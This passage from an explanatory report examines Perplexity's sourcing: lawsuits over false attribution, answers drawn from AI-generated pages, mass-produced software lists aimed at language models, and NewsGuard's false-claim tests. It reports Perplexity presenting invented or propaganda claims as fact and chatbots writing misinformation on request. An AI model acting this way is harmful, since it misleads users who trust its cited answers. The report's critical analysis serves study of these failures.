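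On this point, Perplexity argues that merely citing a source doesn't suggest to consumers that the source is affiliated with the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat*. Because this argument is about how readers understand a citation, it could succeed even if every example in the complaint is accurate. A win for Perplexity would therefore not show that its attributions are reliable.

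Encyclopaedia Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity on 10 September 2025. The New York Times says the suit alleges copyright and trademark infringement. The trademark claim probably alleges false attribution, as in the other two suits, but the newspaper's brief description includes no example.

No court is known to have ruled on whether the false attributions alleged in these claims happened or broke the law. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused on 21 August 2025 to dismiss the Dow Jones suit or transfer it to California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025). Her decision let the case continue but did not settle who was right. Perplexity moved to dismiss the New York Times case in March 2026, blaming any infringement on users' prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright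 Suit Against Perplexity AI*. It is unclear whether the court had ruled on that motion by December 2026, or how far the Dow Jones and Britannica cases had progressed by then.

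## Does it rely on AI-generated or unreliable pages?

Some of Perplexity's false answers match their sources. One, for example, was based on a satirical column about Teslas. Such an answer is called a second-hand hallucination when its source is AI-generated.

In *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity in 2025 for the latest news on search engine optimization, the business of getting websites to rank well. Perplexity answered that Google had just released a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". No such update existed, and Ray could tell at once, partly because Google hadn't named its core updates in years. Perplexity cited two posts on marketing agencies' blogs, both of which Ray judged to be AI-generated. The posts described the update, so a reader who checked both links would probably have been more convinced that it was real.

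Ray thinks the update was fabricated in one AI-generated article, which other automated sites then copied. If so, a chatbot could follow Srinivas's rule of finding its claims in multiple sources and still repeat a false one. Two pages confirm each other only if their authors got the information independently, and a list of links doesn't show whether they did.

In January 2026, Ray posted a fake article about another Google update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours, although Ray's page was the only source for it. Ray doesn't report testing Perplexity with the article.

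### How often Perplexity cited AI-generated pages in 2024

In June 2024, GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, tried to measure Perplexity's reliance on AI-generated pages. In *Second-Hand Hallucinations*, its chief executive, Edward Tian, reported that users needed only three searches on average before Perplexity cited an AI-generated page. Forbes covered the study, which used more than 100 prompts, according to an extract in Nieman Lab.

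The testers entered a prompt, then kept clicking on the follow-up questions that Perplexity suggested until GPTZero's browser extension flagged a source. For example, "What is Apple Intelligence" led to a blog post from a company called MyScale after two clicks. All five prompts about AI and technology brought up a flagged page immediately. Results were better for travel prompts, and searches about hiking in the Alps and safaris in South Africa kept returning the same specialist websites.

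The share of pages flagged is lower than one in three, because each answer has several sources. Venkit and colleagues found that Perplexity displayed five sources per answer in their 2024 sessions. At five sources per answer, an average of three searches to reach a flagged page means the detector flagged about one page in 13.

Some of those flags were probably wrong. GPTZero claims its detector is 97% accurate, according to Android Authority's *Study finds Perplexity uses AI-generated content as sources, amplifying hallucinations* (2024). If this means it wrongly flags 3% of pages written by people, the testers would have met a flagged page after about seven searches on average, even if people had written every page. They needed only three, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole result, but they could account for more than a third of the flags. This is a rough estimate because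 the accuracy figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed AI text.

GPTZero also had an interest in the outcome, since worry about AI-generated text helps it sell detectors. Forbes ran the flagged content through a different detector, which also classified it as AI-generated. This second test makes the published examples more believable, but it doesn't verify GPTZero's average of three searches.

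An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong. When the testers asked about cultural festivals in Kyoto, Perplexity's only source was a LinkedIn article that the detector classed as entirely AI-generated. Tian doesn't point to a mistake in the answer, but relying on one article of unknown quality is a weakness when many better sources cover the subject. Forbes also reported that Perplexity used an AI-generated source for an answer on alternatives to penicillin, where a mistake could do more harm.

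In Tian's best example of an actual error, Perplexity recommended the floating market at Cai Be, Vietnam, which had closed permanently after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The detector classed the source as entirely AI-generated. An old travel guide written by a person could have caused the same error, so a better filter for AI text would not fully solve the problem.

Dmitri Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, told Forbes that the system was "not flawless". He said that Perplexity gives websites trust scores and runs its own software to detect AI-generated content. He also objected that the study was not a "comprehensive evaluation" of Perplexity's sources, which is reasonable given how few topics GPTZero tested. But as Android Authority noted, he didn't explain why the AI-generated pages had got through. A trust score for a whole website probably does little to filter out AI-generated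 articles on LinkedIn, a well-known domain where anyone can post.

### Software lists made for AI models

Some publishers now produce pages in bulk for answer engines to find. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) measured how often Perplexity's models retrieve such pages. Trellner publishes reports on its own website, and it is unclear who owns or funds it. It ran the test and published the results on 2 September 2026, the same day as the Haus Research audit.

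Trellner asked Sonar and Sonar Pro to rank the five best products in each of 380 software categories, from customer management systems to software for museum collections. It sent the questions through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models. The 760 replies included 7,534 citations, about ten each.

Of these citations, 59.8% led to websites outside the 100,000 most popular in Tranco, a public ranking, and 23.4% led to sites outside the top million. Popularity is a poor measure of reliability, because a company that makes museum software may know its field well and still get few visitors. Unreliable sites can also be popular. One of the three sites in the report's title, gitnux.org, ranks 42,759th.

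Gitnux.org, wifitalents.com and worldmetrics.org have published 215,128 machine-generated guides to the "best" software of a given kind, far more than there are kinds of software. Trellner thinks the same operator runs all three sites, because they share a page template and a pair of domain-name servers, and their blogs cover one another's brands. It calls the shared servers strong circumstantial evidence, but not proof. The homepages of gitnux.org and worldmetrics.org are titled "Facts & Grounding Page", which is an odd phrase to show shoppers but makes sense if the pages are meant for language models.

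The three sites supplied 181 of the citations, or 2.4%. They appeared in only 41 of the 380 categories, where they supplied roughly a fifth of the citations if those categories had the usual number. For project estimation software, worldmetrics.org and wifitalents.com both put Float first and Scoro second. A reader who saw both pages cited might think two reviewers had agreed, but one operator had probably produced both lists.

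The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) mistakenly describes this network as the third-largest source behind Perplexity's recommendations. The three sites would come fourth even with their citations added together.

Guideflow.com was the third most cited site, behind the software review site G2 and Reddit, with 194 citations across 96 categories. Guideflow sells interactive product demos, and the cited pages come from its marketing blog. Trellner Research found nothing deceptive about the blog, and Guideflow doesn't compete in any of the 380 categories, so it wasn't recommending its own product over a rival's. Still, a seller of demos seems unlikely to be a good authority on both 3D rendering and telephone menus. Perplexity's models retrieved the blog more often than anything from Gartner, a large research firm that reviews business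 software.

Other vendors do recommend themselves. Minuttia × Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* analysed 18,084 software questions across Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Google Search and Google's AI Overviews. Between 34% and 47% of the "best of" lists cited by these tools were self-promotional. Of those, 87% ranked the vendor's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. These figures aren't specific to Perplexity and suggest that its competitors have much the same problem.

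Sonar and Sonar Pro probably received the same search results in Trellner's test, since each returned exactly 3,767 citations, with almost identical shares from low-ranked sites. If so, the test covered 380 searches, not 760. Trellner also counted every page that the models reported retrieving, though some may have had no influence on the recommendations.

The test covered one day and used the API, so Perplexity's website and app might have given different results. It also covered only shopping questions about software, where companies have a strong financial reason to publish promotional pages. Questions about history or physics would probably bring up fewer of them. However, the test is easy to repeat, because Trellner names the models, the route and the ranking list it used.

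### False claims in the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested chatbots on false news stories since July 2024. According to The Decoder, Perplexity refuted every false claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims in 46.67% of its answers in August 2025. Of the ten chatbots tested that month, only Inflection's Pi did worse, at 56.67%. Gemini repeated false claims in 16.67% of its answers and Claude in 10%.

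Those decimal places make the test look larger than it was. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests each chatbot on ten false claims, each presented in three ways, for a total of 30 answers. Perplexity's 46.67% is therefore 14 answers out of 30. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 64%. For August 2024, when Perplexity repeated no false claims, the interval runs from 0% to about 11%.

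The real uncertainty is wider, because the 30 answers aren't independent. A chatbot that repeats a false story when asked one way will often repeat it when asked another way. In the extreme case, where all three answers about a claim always agree, the test has only ten separate observations, and the intervals become roughly 21% to 74% for 2025 and 0% to 28% for 2024. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain a rise from zero to 14, but the exact size of the rise is very uncertain.

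The false claims also change from month to month, and some are harder to refute than others. The average across chatbots rose from 20% in July 2025, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), to 35% in August. That 15-point rise is almost as large as the 17-point rise between August 2024 and August 2025. The July test included one more chatbot, but that can't account for most of the difference. The claims tested in August 2025 may have been harder to refute.

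NewsGuard's three prompts represent different kinds of user. The first asks neutrally whether the claim is true, and the second assumes it is true and asks for details. The third comes from a "malign actor" trying to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, for example by asking for an article that promotes the false claim. A chatbot that writes the article has failed to refuse a harmful request, which is a different problem from relying on a bad source.

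Perplexity repeated false claims in 14 of 30 answers, but that score is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the ten malign prompts succeeded. Its rate on the other 20 prompts could be anywhere from 20% (four answers), if all ten malign prompts succeeded, to 70% (14 answers), if none did. NewsGuard also counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim with only a warning to be cautious.

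In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the leading and malign prompts on the grounds that real people use chatbots in these ways. That is a good reason to include them in a test of chatbot safety, but the combined score doesn't estimate how often Perplexity misleads someone who asks an honest question about the news. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, because it sells testing to AI companies and licenses its database of false claims to them.

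### Why the score might have got worse

NewsGuard attributes the higher average to web search. The ten chatbots refused or failed to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 (*August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 2024), but answered every prompt a year later. In *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), NewsGuard argues that the companies had connected their chatbots to a "polluted online information ecosystem", which includes websites that Russian propagandists set up to spread false stories.

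This explanation doesn't fit Perplexity well. Perplexity had searched the web since 2022, and its perfect score in August 2024 means it wasn't refusing any of the prompts, so it had no refusals to give up. More bad pages on the web, a change in the underlying model or a change in how Perplexity ranks sources could each have contributed to the decline. Euronews (2025) notes that NewsGuard's report doesn't explain it.

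Some of Perplexity's errors come from bad sources. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". A Russian influence operation had invented the remark. Perplexity presented it as fact and cited social media posts, and five of the others also repeated it.

Well-regarded sources can cause the same problem. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a false story spread that a Chinese cargo plane had secretly flown to Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that Perplexity's automated account on X told users that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the story. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au had both carried it, and NewsGuard gives them trust scores of 75 and 100 out of 100, respectively. Flight records showed that none of the planes had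 entered Iranian airspace. Filtering out AI-generated pages and disreputable sites would not have prevented this error, but Perplexity could have attributed the claim to the two outlets without confirming it.

Perplexity did better on a topic with plenty of official information. In a test about the 2024 UK general election, the Reuters Institute (2024) judged 83% of Perplexity's answers correct, compared with 78% for ChatGPT-4o. The rest were partly correct or false. Both chatbots often cited well-known news organisations, public authorities and fact-checkers. These results are compatible with NewsGuard's because election questions have official answers that are easy to find, whereas NewsGuard picks claims because they are false and spreading. The Reuters Institute's questions are probably closer to what most people ask.

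### What the 2026 tests cover

NewsGuard tested Perplexity again in 2026 but did not publish an individual score for it on its public results pages. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a January average of just over 28% for 11 chatbots, including Perplexity, which was also in the May edition. The average doesn't show whether Perplexity had recovered, so its latest individual score is still the one from August 2025, which is more than a year old.

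Two other tests from 2026 had more encouraging results, but neither fills the gap. In July, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* put 30 questions, based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. The chatbots refuted the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. NPR didn't test Perplexity, so the results don't directly measure its reliability. NPR also used only neutral and leading questions, without NewsGuard's malign prompts, so its results are hard to compare with the earlier scores.

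The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It is unclear whether Perplexity was one of them. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 questions, some on disputed subjects such as asylum support and voter ID. None of the chatbots repeated the main false claims about these sensitive subjects. They more often gave outdated information or presented rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.
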